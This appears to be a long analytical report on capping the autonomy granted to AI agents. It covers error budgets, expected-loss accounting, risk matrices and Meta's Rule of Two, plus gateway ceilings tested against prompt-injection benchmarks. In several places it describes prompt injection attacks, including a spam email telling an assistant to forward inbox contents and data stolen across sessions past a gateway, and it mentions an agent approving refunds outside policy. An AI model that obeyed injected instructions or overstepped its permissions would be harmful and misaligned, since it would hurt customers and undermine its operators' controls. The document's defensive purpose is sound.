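The third row needs a further exception, because the company should always be free to withdraw autonomy, even during a freeze. It may need to, since a freeze stops new grants but leaves existing ones in place. That makes sense for the game, where most failures come from changes. But if a fraudster discovers in month 7 how to exploit a permission the agent has had since month 5, blocking launch 8 won't stop him.

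The opposite case, an unspent budget, is more worrying. Treynor Sloss tells developers whose service is within its SLO to launch whatever they want, but that is bad advice for a new grant of autonomy. Before launch 2, the agent's unspent budget reflects how well it sent routine replies. It has never paid a refund, so its record contains almost no evidence about how well it would do so.

### Exposure before failure

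An error budget counts failures that have already happened, but a grant of autonomy creates exposure as soon as it takes effect. When the support company raises the refund limit from $50 to $500 at launch 4, the most it can lose on one mistaken refund immediately rises tenfold, even though the error count has not changed.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss write in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (USENIX, 2024) that error budgets worked well for simple web services, but that some of Google's products now have "losses that must never occur", such as privacy breaches and data loss. They describe these products as having error budgets of zero.

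A 2021 outage at Google shows that a system can be exposed for weeks before it fails. An automatic tool reduced a service's quota of computing resources when the service seemed to be using less than its share. The tool received a figure for one critical service that was much too low, and it scheduled a large cut. The system held the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. During those weeks, the system was in what safety engineers call a hazard state, a condition that leads to a loss if the surrounding circumstances are bad enough. An error budget would not have registered the pending cut, because it caused no failed requests.

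Google has since turned to a hazard analysis method developed at MIT. Engineers list the actions each part of a system can take, ask when each action would be unsafe, and look for the wrong information or missing message that could cause it. At the support company, they would ask when paying a refund is unsafe. One answer is "when someone has just changed the customer's payment details", which would reveal the redirected refund before launch 5. The USENIX article reports that analyses taking some engineer-weeks each found hundreds of scenarios at Google. These are the company's own figures, and the article doesn't estimate how many outages the work prevented. Still, the founder of Google's reliability teams co-wrote it, and he helped make error budgets popular, so his account of the budgets' limits deserves to be taken seriously.

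### Failures that nobody counts

Only detected failures count against an error budget. Failures are easier to detect in web services because a failed request usually produces an error code. But when the support agent pays a refund that the customer wasn't owed, the payment system records a successful transaction and the customer has no reason to complain. The agent that IBM found approving refunds outside policy had received good reviews for doing so.

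Detection can fail for ordinary web services too. Evernote, the other customer in McCoy and Forsgren's report, first measured availability with an outside program that tried to reach the service every minute. The program needed at least 75 seconds to register a failure, so a major incident in which the service repeatedly went down and came back might not have used any of the error budget. Evernote later switched to counting users' actual requests. This account is more credible than a claim of success because the company is admitting a fault in its own measurement.

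Thurgood's policy partly addresses the problem. If engineers find that they misclassified errors, and that counting them correctly would have put the service over its budget, the team must work on reliability. But this rule applies only once somebody has noticed the misclassification.

Giving an AI agent more autonomy can make its errors harder to find, because the check the company removes is often the one that caught them. Before launch 12, a colleague gives a second opinion on each dispute. Suppose the agent decides 100 disputes wrongly in four weeks and the colleague catches 90. After the launch removes this check, the agent decides 110 wrongly, and 30% of the affected customers complain. Recorded errors fall from 90 to 33, so the agent appears to have improved even though it makes 10% more errors.

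Random checks correct much of this. If staff reread 1,000 of the 20,000 conversations and find errors in 20, the company can estimate that there are about 400 errors, with a range of roughly 250 to 600. Even the low end is over the budget of 200. Someone outside the product teams should choose the sample, because those teams have a reason not to look very hard for errors that would stop their launches.

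### How many clean runs would be enough?

Sampling works for common errors, but serious ones are rare, and a short record without any says little about their rate. If each run of an agent fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

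The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 333. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the company needs about 300,000 clean runs. If one run fails, it needs about 474,000 runs in total.

At 20,000 conversations every four weeks, the support agent would take 60 weeks to complete 300,000. But the company gives it a new permission every month, and its record before the latest permission is only partial evidence of how it will behave now. If the company counts only the conversations since it granted that permission, it has about 20,000. With no failures among them, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 6,700, or three failures in the next 20,000 conversations. If each failure is a data leak that costs $50,000, the company cannot rule out expected harm of $150,000 a month, ten times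 the $15,000 cap in the earlier example.

The true rate may be far lower, since 3/n is only an upper bound. A company can also learn from other evidence, such as how the agent is built and what permissions it lacks. Simulation is the most promising way to shorten the wait, because a company can run 300,000 test conversations much faster than it can serve 300,000 customers. But those results apply only to customers who resemble the simulated ones, and OpenAI found failures in monitored use that its tests had missed.

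The calculation also assumes that the company notices every failure and that the runs are independent, and both assumptions tend to make the bound too low. If the company detects only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n and the company needs 600,000 clean runs. The runs share the same model, so a trick that works on the agent once may well work a thousand times, and 300,000 ordinary conversations provide little evidence about a trick that no one has tried yet.

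### Harm that outlasts the window

If an error budget covers only the past four weeks, an error stops counting against it after that. This is reasonable for downtime, because a player who couldn't start a game on March 1 loses nothing more on March 29, when the failure stops counting. But if the support agent sends a customer's address and order history to a stranger on March 1, the stranger still has them on March 29, even though the budget has recovered.

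Renewing the allowance is also a problem. The game can have 1,000 errors every four weeks, or 13,000 a year, and its users may be content, but nobody would want to give the support agent a new allowance of data leaks every four weeks.

Counting errors equally makes this worse. Google compares two failures of a contacts app that could produce the same number of errors. In the first, profile pictures don't load, and engineers work to fix the fault promptly. In the second, users see other people's private contacts, and Google considers it appropriate to take the whole service down while engineers investigate. The support company could weight errors by how much harm they do, but it is hard to construct a common scale for very different harms.

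### Where an error budget fits

Error budgets suit errors that are frequent enough to measure, visible enough to count and easy enough to correct. Only some of the support agent's errors meet all three conditions.

| Error | How often | How the company finds out | Can it be put right? | Use an error budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong delivery date in a reply | Often | Complaints and samples | Yes, with a corrected reply | Yes |
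| Two replies to one question | Often | Logs | Yes, with an apology | Yes |
| $30 refund on the wrong order | Fairly often | Mostly samples | Usually | Yes, if staff check samples |
| $500 refund redirected to a fraudster | Rarely | The real customer complains, perhaps weeks later | Rarely | No |
| Customer's details sent to a stranger | Rarely | Perhaps never | No | No |

For the first three errors, the company can adopt nearly all of Thurgood's policy. An overspent budget is a good reason to stop adding autonomy, because an agent that makes too many small mistakes is not ready for more responsibility. Each new grant of autonomy still needs its own review when the budget is unspent, because that shows only that the agent is doing its present work acceptably.

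The last two errors call for controls that work before anything fails, such as hazard analysis before each launch and a cap on how much autonomy the company grants. If either error happens anyway, the company should suspend the permission involved after a single case, however much of the month's budget is left.

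## Can different grants of autonomy be added into one total?

A cap on total autonomy needs a common unit for measuring different grants. Suppose one team at a company wants to raise an agent's refund limit by $300, another wants the agent to run for eight more hours each night, and a third wants it to delete old customer records. Dollars, hours and records have no common unit. The company could cap the number of grants instead, but then permission to delete records would count the same as permission to send delivery reminders. Teams would also have a reason to bundle several permissions into one grant.

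Risk managers have the same difficulty when they compare a fire with a data breach. Many of them rate each risk for likelihood and severity, say from 1 to 5, and combine the two ratings in a grid called a risk matrix. A company could rate grants of autonomy in the same way and add up the results, but the total would be misleading.

### Why ratings don't add up

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains why adding or multiplying ordinal ratings is a mistake. Weight is measured on a ratio scale, so 10 kilograms is twice 5 kilograms, and together they make 15. Finishing places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, so second place plus third place doesn't make fifth place. Severity ratings are ordinal too, so multiplying a severity of 3 by a likelihood of 2 gives 6, but that 6 has no clear unit.

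The arithmetic can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example about two fuel leaks, rated under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk and the second a high one. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

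Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). When the frequent hazards are mild and the severe ones are rare, a matrix can lead to worse-than-random decisions. Agents' permissions probably follow this pattern, because a company will let an agent take actions that could do little harm thousands of times before it allows any that could do serious harm. Cox recommends using matrices with caution, while Krisper would replace them with estimates in real units.

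### Testing two autonomy scales and a score

Published autonomy levels are also ordinal. Feng and colleagues' five levels describe the user's role, from operator to observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a five-level scale from ExxonMobil for the autonomy a company allows. At A1 the agent does single tasks when a person calls on it, and at A2 it gives advice. At A3 it carries out work under supervision, and at A4 it pursues goals without step-by-step supervision. At A5 people set only the policies within which it operates.

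Suppose one company has two agents at level 3, and another has one at level 4 and one at level 1. Adding the levels gives 6 for the first company and 5 for the second. But the numbers are only labels, and the levels could just as well be numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The totals would then be 8 and 9, so the second company would have the higher total, although nothing about the agents has changed.

The levels are also too coarse for a budget. The tenfold rise in the support company's refund limit at launch 4 might not move the agent up a level on either scale, so a cap on levels could fail to restrict it.

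Neither source proposes adding levels. Zheng and colleagues first assess what an agent can do, which sets the highest level it could have, and then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the agent needs a redesign. This method only requires comparing levels, which an ordinal scale permits.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, go further and calculate a score for agents at financial institutions:

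R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the potential impact of an error, from 1 to 10, and A is autonomy, from 1 to 5. T is the total weight of the agent's tools, capped at 20. Each tool is weighted from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. The highest possible score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more go into the strictest tier, and those below 15.2 go into the lightest.

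The ranking depends on the size of the gaps between ratings. In the paper's simulated inventory of 17 agents, a counterparty exposure calculator scores 18.2 (I = 8, A = 3, T = 9.5) and a market data normalizer scores 18.0 (I = 6, A = 4, T = 9). If autonomy level 4 were numbered 4.1, the normalizer would score 18.36 and rank above the calculator. The definitions of the levels give no reason to prefer either number. At level 3 a person reviews activity logs daily, and at level 4 routine actions go unreviewed, but nobody has measured how far apart the two levels are.

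The weighting and the limit of 20 on T fix a fault in simpler scores. If the score were I × A plus the tool weights, with no limit, an agent in the inventory with 60 read-only tools would score 32 and rank above three agents from the middle tier, including one that values collateral. The paper's formula gives the read-only agent 9.2, well inside the lightest tier. But four tools for irreversible actions also bring T to 20, so an agent with the same low I and A and four tools for wiring money would score 9.2 too. A careful assessor would give that agent a higher impact rating, but then the company would be relying more on the assessor's judgment than on the formula. The impact scale also overlaps with the autonomy scale, because the top impact rating describes an agent with write access and no human confirmation.

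Narayanan and Nagaraj use the score to decide how thoroughly to test each agent, and a rough ranking may be good enough for that. But the scores would not work as units in an autonomy budget, because adding them gives misleading totals. Six copies of the inventory's reporting formatter, at 4.8 each, add up to 28.8, which is above the threshold for the strictest tier, but that doesn't make them as dangerous as an agent that executes trades.

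### Expected loss

Money is a better unit because it is a ratio scale. Suppose an agent has three permissions, with the following invented figures.

| Permission | Uses a month | Error rate | Cost per error | Errors a month | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 2,000 | 0.5% | $200 | 10 | $2,000 |
| Overnight actions | 10,000 | 1% | $5 | 100 | $500 |
| Deletions | 20 | 0.1% | $50,000 | 0.02 | $1,000 |
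| Total | | | | | $3,500 |

The company can add these losses, compare the total with the value of the agent's work and see which permission costs most. But the average doesn't show how much the company can lose in a bad month. A wrong deletion happens about once in 50 months. In a typical month the company loses about $2,500, but in a month with a wrong deletion it loses about $52,500, fifteen times the average. The chance of at least one wrong deletion in a year is about 21%.

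If the company's only rule is a cap of $3,500, a team can halve the number of deletions and use the $500 this saves to double the overnight actions. The total stays the same, and a single mistake can still cost $50,000.

The deletion figure is also the hardest to check. At 20 deletions a month, the company would need about 3,000 deletions without an error, or twelve and a half years, to show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000. After one year without an error, it could rule out only rates above about 1.25%. At that rate, deletions would cost $12,500 a month instead of $1,000. The total therefore depends heavily on an error rate that the company can barely estimate, whereas a few months of records would give it a good estimate for refunds.

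### Combinations and the Rule of Two

Averages can be added even when errors tend to happen together, so correlation alone doesn't make the $3,500 wrong. But each estimate must account for every other permission the agent has, and a team that looks only at its own grant will miss what that grant makes possible together with the others. The support agent's redirected refund was one example. A better-known example is data theft through prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something the agent reads and the agent follows them.

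In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that reads strangers' emails but has no access to private data has nothing for an attacker to steal. If it has private data but reads only trusted material, an attacker can't give it instructions, and if it can't send anything out, an attacker can't receive the data. Each permission may be acceptable alone, and so may any two together, but all three let an attacker steal the data.

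Setting a price for each permission can't represent a risk that depends on the combination. Suppose theft causes no losses until the agent has all three permissions, then causes losses of $5,000 a month. The team that requests the last permission will appear to have caused the entire $5,000, although the other two permissions contributed just as much.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) instead caps the combination. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

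- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state (edits a record, for instance) or communicates externally

An agent that needs all three in one session should not operate autonomously. It needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions, or another reliable check.

Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical email assistant. A spam message contains instructions to collect the private contents of the user's inbox and forward them to an attacker. The developer can block the attack by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, by keeping it away from real data, or by having a person check each new message before it is sent. An agent may also change configuration partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

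Each property is either present or absent, so the rule needs no units and is easy to apply at a launch review. It would have affected the support company as early as launch 1. An agent that answers customers' messages reads text from strangers, sends text out, and probably has access to customer records. The company would have to restrict one of these before letting the agent send replies unchecked, perhaps by giving it no customer records while it handles routine questions.

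Willison thinks the rule permits too much. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), he objects that Meta treats the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as safe, when it can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads strangers' messages and edits a company's public help pages could be tricked into publishing a scammer's phone number. Willison acknowledges that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple, but his objection is right. A company should treat the rule as a minimum and also restrict the pairs that are dangerous in its own business.

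Meta also acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover an agent's ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges, that a user may confirm a warning without reading it, and that the rule fits poorly with background work, where stopping for approval is disruptive or ineffective.

### Separate ceilings

A company can also do without a common unit by setting several limits and requiring the agent to stay under all of them. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes six ceilings, which the system sets at the start of each session and the agent cannot change. The right-hand column below gives invented settings for the support agent.

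| Ceiling | Possible setting |
|---|---|
| Delegation depth | Sub-agents may not start further sub-agents |
| Blast radius (how much the agent's actions could affect) | One customer's records |
| Irreversible effects | Two payments |
| Data sensitivity | Order history, but no card numbers |
| Combinations across domains | No work in both accounts and payments |
| Computing cost | $2 |

Under separate ceilings, an agent that uses less computing than its ceiling allows can't make a third payment in exchange. A gateway outside the model checks every action, so an attacker who manipulates the model still has to get past the gateway. Whatever a parent agent has already used counts against its sub-agent's ceilings, which can't be higher than the parent's. By default, the blast-radius ceiling falls by 30% at each handover, so a sub-agent three handovers down has about a third of the original. These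 sub-agent rules would matter at launches 9 and 10, when the support company let its agent start sub-agents and let those sub-agents pay refunds.

The gateway also blocks listed combinations of actions, such as reading confidential data and then sending a message outside the company. The list can be much shorter than the support company's 66 pairs of grants, because it grows with the number of outcomes the company wants to prevent. In Muruaga's tests, each setting needed three to nine forbidden pairs and at most eight longer sequences.

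The main tests used two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. In 609 AgentDojo cases, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action right after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the attacker already controlled the model. The InjecAgent tests checked 1,054 prepared attacks against the gateway's rules.

| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
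| AgentDojo: destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulating records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

Most direct-harm attacks got past the gateway because they needed only one permitted action with harmful details, which the gateway doesn't check. The list of forbidden combinations also has to be complete. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate for data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%.

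The protection made the agent less useful. Across 949 AgentDojo cases, the share of user tasks it completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions. In banking, the share fell by 18.8 and 10 points respectively. In travel, it fell by 4 points when the actions were refused and essentially not at all when they could be approved. A company might accept such losses for an agent that moves money but not for one that arranges meetings.

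These results are better evidence for forbidding combinations than for setting numerical ceilings. The list of forbidden combinations and a check against the user's stated task blocked most of the attacks in the table. Muruaga tested the ceilings mainly in 99 scripted scenarios in which agents delegated to one another, all of which ended as expected. He also tested them in a few attacks of his own design. In one, the gateway stopped an agent that tried to make three transfers under a ceiling of two. All the benchmarks are synthetic, and the paper has no data from a working deployment.

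One of the six ceilings has the same problem as ratings. The blast-radius score is a weighted sum of how many people or systems a resource affects (40%), how hard it is to undo the effects (40%) and how sensitive the data is (20%). A calendar entry scores 0.14 and a customer's personal record 0.72, so touching six calendar entries would use up more of the ceiling than touching the customer's record. Muruaga's proof that a sub-agent's reach never exceeds its parent's holds for any weights, so it doesn't show that these weights are meaningful.

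The ceilings also cover only single sessions, which is the larger gap. When a test attack read data in one session and sent it out in another, the gateway allowed it. A fraudster could similarly change the payment details at the support company on Monday and ask for the refund on Tuesday. Session limits don't control the total either. An agent that may pay one refund of $500 per conversation could still pay out $10 million over 20,000 conversations. Meta's rule also applies within a session, so a company that uses either the ceilings or Meta's rule also needs a limit that covers a month or a year.

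### What Anthropic measured in use

Ceilings and permissions determine what an agent may do, but users also decide how much of that autonomy it exercises. Anthropic's 2026 study of this used whole sessions of Claude Code, its own coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from agents its customers had built. A tool call is a single request by an agent to use a tool, such as a database or an email program. The tool calls cover many more kinds of work than the Claude Code sessions, but Anthropic can't use them to see how separate actions combine.

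In Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent work without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work between stops) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are moving from approving each step to watching and intervening. This seems plausible for code, which people can run and test. Anthropic notes that the change may be slower or look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. The finding also suggests a weakness in limits that depend on human approval, such as Meta's exception for agents with all three properties, because many users will eventually turn approvals off if they can.

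The longest turns, about one in a thousand, nearly doubled in length over three months, while the median turn hardly changed from around 45 seconds. A company that tracked only the median would have missed this growth in autonomy, just as one that tracks only its $3,500 average would miss the $50,000 deletion.

Anthropic had its model Claude rate the risk and autonomy of each sampled tool call from 1 to 10, then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores. The two scores often differed. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. A budget based on the autonomy score alone would restrict sending reminders more than retrieving medical records.

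Claude judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, which is about 8,000 calls in the sample. The low percentage is reassuring about the typical action, but it doesn't show how much harm each irreversible action could do. In the expected-loss example, deletions are under 0.2% of the agent's actions but account for 29% of its expected loss.

The scores have other weaknesses. Claude rated how people use its own developer's products, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data, though they checked the ratings against internal data where they could. Claude sometimes labeled calls as involving a human when none was involved, so the 73% figure for calls that appeared to have a person in the loop is probably too high. It also couldn't distinguish real actions from tests, and many of the riskiest calls may have been security evaluations.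 The sample covers one provider and gives more weight to agents that make many calls.

Anthropic sensibly treats the scores as better for comparing actions than for measuring any one of them. Averaging the scores still assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 7 to 8. A company can use them to decide where to look first, but not to calculate how much autonomy it has left to grant.

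### Choosing a measure for each decision

| Decision | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| How thoroughly to review an agent | Autonomy level or risk tier |
| Whether a frequent action is worth its errors | Expected monthly loss |
| Whether the company can afford a rare mistake | Largest loss from one error |
| Whether to add a permission to those the agent already has | List of forbidden combinations |
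| How much an agent may do in one session | Separate ceilings |
| Whether users are checking less than before | Auto-approval rates and longest turns |

A company can add up some of its grants if it has good estimates of the losses they could cause and tests the permissions together. In the example, refunds and overnight actions qualify because their errors are frequent enough to count, but deletions need a separate limit.

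Suppose the company allows expected losses of up to $5,000 a month and no single error above $10,000. The agent's expected losses are $3,500 a month, which is within the first limit, but one wrong deletion could exceed the second. Since there are only 20 deletions a month, a person could easily approve each one, and the agent would keep the two permissions it uses most. The $1,500 of unused allowance would not justify letting it delete records without approval, and nor would a long run of correct refunds.

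## How would a cap on newly granted autonomy work?

An autonomy budget caps either the new autonomy a company grants in each period or the total outstanding. It settles how much new autonomy the company should grant in a year, which limits on single errors and single sessions leave open. The term can also refer to two narrower kinds of limit, neither of which addresses incremental approval.

### Limits on tasks, sessions and launches

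Some budgets limit a single task. An agent that gets stuck can call the same tool hundreds of times and run up a large bill. *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, therefore recommends spending limits per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, with automatic cutoffs. Teams can limit steps or tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in the same way.

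Other budgets, such as Muruaga's ceilings, limit an agent's authority within one session.

Limits on tasks and sessions hold an agent to its current settings, but each launch can change those settings. Only a cap across launches limits how much autonomy the organization adds through those changes. The support company could have limited every task and session all year and still have ended with 3.14 times its original harm. It would have raised the refund ceiling from $50 to $500 at launch 4 and extended the daily spending limit to cover the night at launch 6.

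### Bhati's proposal

*Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a paper about agents that write software, uses the term for something between these. It argues that organizations should treat autonomy as a privilege with a budget. Each task uses up money (mostly for computing), some of the organization's tolerance for risk, and the attention of the people who review and repair the work. An agent should have only as much autonomy as all three budgets allow.

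To decide how an agent should do a task, the organization compares the possible plans and picks the plan p with the highest value of

E[V(p)] − λC(p) − μE[L(p)] − νH(p)

V is the value of work that passes the organization's checks, C is the cost, L is the loss from failure, H is the human attention the plan needs, and E is the expected value. The organization chooses the weights λ, μ and ν and rules out any plan that breaks its security or reliability requirements.

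Suppose the support agent can either pay a refund without approval or ask a person to approve it. The figures below are invented, with λ = 1 and attention priced at $0.50 a minute.

| | Agent pays alone | Person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Value | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Computing | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Expected loss | $1.00 | $0.20 |
| Attention | None | $1.50 (3 minutes) |
| Result if μ = 1 | $3.80 | $3.10 |
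| Result if μ = 2 | $2.80 | $2.90 |

The agent should make the payment on its own if the company gives a dollar of expected loss the same weight as any other dollar, but a person should approve the payment if the company gives expected losses twice the weight. Bhati lets each organization choose its own weights.

Bhati reports no experiments testing the proposal and lists the autonomy budget among constructs "to be validated". The formula is also looser than three joint limits, because a plan with enough value can offset a high expected loss unless a separate requirement forbids it. The calculation covers only one task at a time, so the support company could run it before every refund and still add a new kind of task each month.

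The attention budget would also be useful in a cap across launches. Bhati cites research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that found autonomous coding agents raised the number of code changes by 180% but software releases by only 30%, and takes this as a sign that review and testing had become the bottleneck. The support company could also run short of reviewers. If it has 160 staff hours a month to check the agent's work, and each grant needs 16 hours of sampling, it can supervise ten grants. Launches 11 and 12 would have to wait even if their expected harm were small.

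### Speed and total

A cap that applies across launches needs a unit of measurement. Expected monthly loss works for frequent errors. One point can stand for an added $100 of expected monthly loss, which is 1% of the support agent's total at first release. Launch 1 then uses 10 points, launch 2 uses 11, and all twelve launches together use 214. Rare, severe errors are not counted in points and have separate limits.

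If the company may grant 10 points a quarter, the agent can gain 40 points in a year, less than a fifth of what it gained without a cap. But the allowance renews every quarter, so it limits how fast autonomy grows, not the total. A cap on the amount outstanding limits the total but lets the agent reach it at any speed. The table sets that cap at 50 points, equivalent to the $15,000 limit on monthly harm in the earlier example.

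| Rule | Most points after one year | Most points after three years | Expected monthly harm after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a quarter | 40 | 120 | $22,000 |
| 50 points outstanding | 50 | 50 | $15,000 |
| Both | 40 | 50 | $15,000 |

With only the cap on the amount outstanding, the company could grant all 50 points in the first week, before it had any records of how the agent behaved. It should use both caps. It would then reach 50 points in the fifth quarter, and after that it could grant more autonomy only if it made room by withdrawing an earlier grant or improving a safeguard.

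The cap on the amount outstanding is harder to run because someone has to estimate the total. For a regulatory reform target, the UK government's *Technical Annex* puts the starting total between £19.0 billion and £25.9 billion, so the high estimate is 36% above the low one. Officials chose a rough method partly because earlier experience suggested that a detailed assessment would be expensive and difficult. A company with a register of its dozen grants has a much easier job than a government with thousands of rules, but its total will still be uncertain.

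### Rules for spending points

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who sets the caps? | The person or committee that chooses the baseline, before the period starts |
| What does a launch cost? | The rise in the whole agent's expected harm, which somebody outside the launching team checks |
| Does a withdrawn grant return its cost? | Yes under the cap on the amount outstanding, no under the quarterly cap |
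| Does unused allowance carry over? | Not from one quarter to the next |
| May teams trade? | Yes, within one agent |
| Who may grant exceptions? | An executive who is not responsible for the agent's growth, and the points still count |

Withdrawing a permission doesn't restore the quarterly allowance, because that cap exists to give reviewers time. A team that swaps one 10-point grant for another leaves the total unchanged, but the new permission has no record of use and still needs watching.

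The company also has to work out how many points a withdrawal frees. Suppose permission to issue refunds adds 5 points alone, permission to edit accounts adds 3 alone, and the two together add another 15 because an agent with both could redirect refunds, for a total of 23. Withdrawing either permission also removes the 15 points for the combination, so withdrawing refunds first would free 20 points and withdrawing edits first would free 18. If the company fixed those figures in advance and then withdrew both, it would free 38 points from permissions that had used only 23. It should instead reassess the agent after each withdrawal.

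Trading one permission for another within the same agent doesn't change that agent's total autonomy. Trades between agents could give one agent all the autonomy available to the group, so each agent needs its own cap on how much it holds at any time.

### Apple's daily privacy allowance

Differential privacy is a way to collect statistics about people while limiting what anyone can learn about any one person. In Apple's version, the user's device adds random noise to each piece of data before sending it. A privacy loss of ε means that the risk to a person's privacy can rise by a factor of up to e^ε, which is 2.7 when ε is 1. Adding up the losses from several submissions gives a proven upper limit on the total loss, so privacy loss is a sounder unit than any available for autonomy.

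Apple had not published its settings. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked them out from experiments and from the code. Each submission had a loss of only 1 or 2, but the system permitted many submissions a day:

| Type of data | Loss per submission | Submissions a day | Daily loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
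| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Searches | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

The allowance renewed every day and had no lifetime limit, so a year's total could reach 5,840. Unused allowance rolled over, so someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could then incur a loss of 20 in two days by typing emoji in ten languages.

These figures are upper limits on what the design allowed. Links into apps were apparently not yet active on the Mac, so the real maximum was 6 a day, and Apple sent the data without user identifiers, which may have reduced the risk further. The study describes software from 2017, so it can't establish Apple's current settings. It shows that careful limits on each submission and each day can leave the total unlimited, even when the unit of measurement is good. Tang and colleagues asked Apple to set a meaningful limit for the lifetime of a device, which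 would cap the total.

Apple also raised the allowance over time. Between two versions of the Mac software, it doubled the daily number of new words and added health data as a category with its own allowance. A test version of the next iPhone software permitted at least 29 more a day. Apple had made the settings hard for users to tamper with, but it could change them itself without telling anyone. A company with an autonomy budget should therefore make new kinds of autonomy share the existing cap and log every increase where people outside the product teams can see it.

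### What regulatory budgets left out

Governments have tried something closer to a cap on grants. Britain introduced "one in, one out" in 2011, which required departments to offset the cost of new rules for business by cutting other rules. It moved to "one in, two out" in 2013 and, for many rules, "one in, three out" in 2016. Canada has had a one-for-one rule since 2012. In the US, Executive Order 13771 of 2017 required agencies to cut two rules for each new one and to keep added costs under a cap. Requiring a full offset in effect caps the amount outstanding at today's level.

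In Britain, most new rules didn't count towards the budget. Ollerenshaw (2023), in *Burden Reduction*, classified 9,150 statutory instruments (rules that ministers make under powers from Parliament) from 2010 to 2019. Of these, 56% were out of scope and another 26% fell under an exclusion, mostly because they dealt with tax or put EU law into effect. Only about 7% were counted as an addition, a removal or a change with no net cost. Some of the uncounted rules were routine, such as changes to the funding of particular schools, so these shares don't by themselves show evasion.

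The way officials claimed exclusions is more worrying. If they decided that a rule was exempt, the independent committee that checked cost estimates never saw it, and almost half of the excluded instruments had no impact assessment. From the 2017 Parliament, departments could also self-certify that a rule's effect was below £5 million a year. In 2019, 53 instruments used that exemption, while eight counted as an addition or a removal. The target also excluded tax, although 46% of small businesses named tax administration as a burden, according to the National Audit Office's *The Business Impact Target*.

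Canada exempted 124 of the 212 rules that added paperwork between 2012 and 2021, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the internal review of the Red Tape Reduction Act*. Most of the exempted rules had low costs, but businesses still said that the exemptions weakened the policy. An autonomy budget should have exceptions too, because an urgent fix may need a new permission. But the company should still count the points against the team's budget and require the team to offset them later.

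### What counted as a removal

One part of Canada's rule counts dollars and another counts regulations. By March 2021, the government had removed C$83.6 million a year of paperwork costs and added C$23.1 million. It had also repealed 248 regulations, but 87% of them had imposed no paperwork on businesses. Regulators told the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat that counting regulations could encourage them to write a few long, broad ones. A company that required one permission to be withdrawn for each new one would probably get back the permissions its agents never used.

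The US order defined additions more narrowly than removals. *Accounting for regulatory reform under Executive Order 13771* (Dooling, Febrizio and Pérez, 2019) explains that a new rule counted only if it imposed costs and was "significant", a class that gets White House review, whereas a removal could be any size. Agencies also got credit for withdrawing earlier proposals that had never taken effect, and if they delayed one rule several times, each delay counted. For fiscal 2018, the government reported 176 removals against 14 additions, or about 13 to 1. When only significant actions are counted on both sides, the ratio is 4 to 1.

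A 2025 successor, Executive Order 14192, requires ten removals for each addition. OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192*, from the White House office that reviews regulations, reports 129 removals per addition and savings of $211.8 billion. But the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) reports that the Treasury accounts for 61% of those savings and changed no regulations. The Treasury's list consists mainly of tax guidance that it declared obsolete, and it is hard to see how this saved anyone money, since some of the guidance was about laws that Congress had repealed years before.

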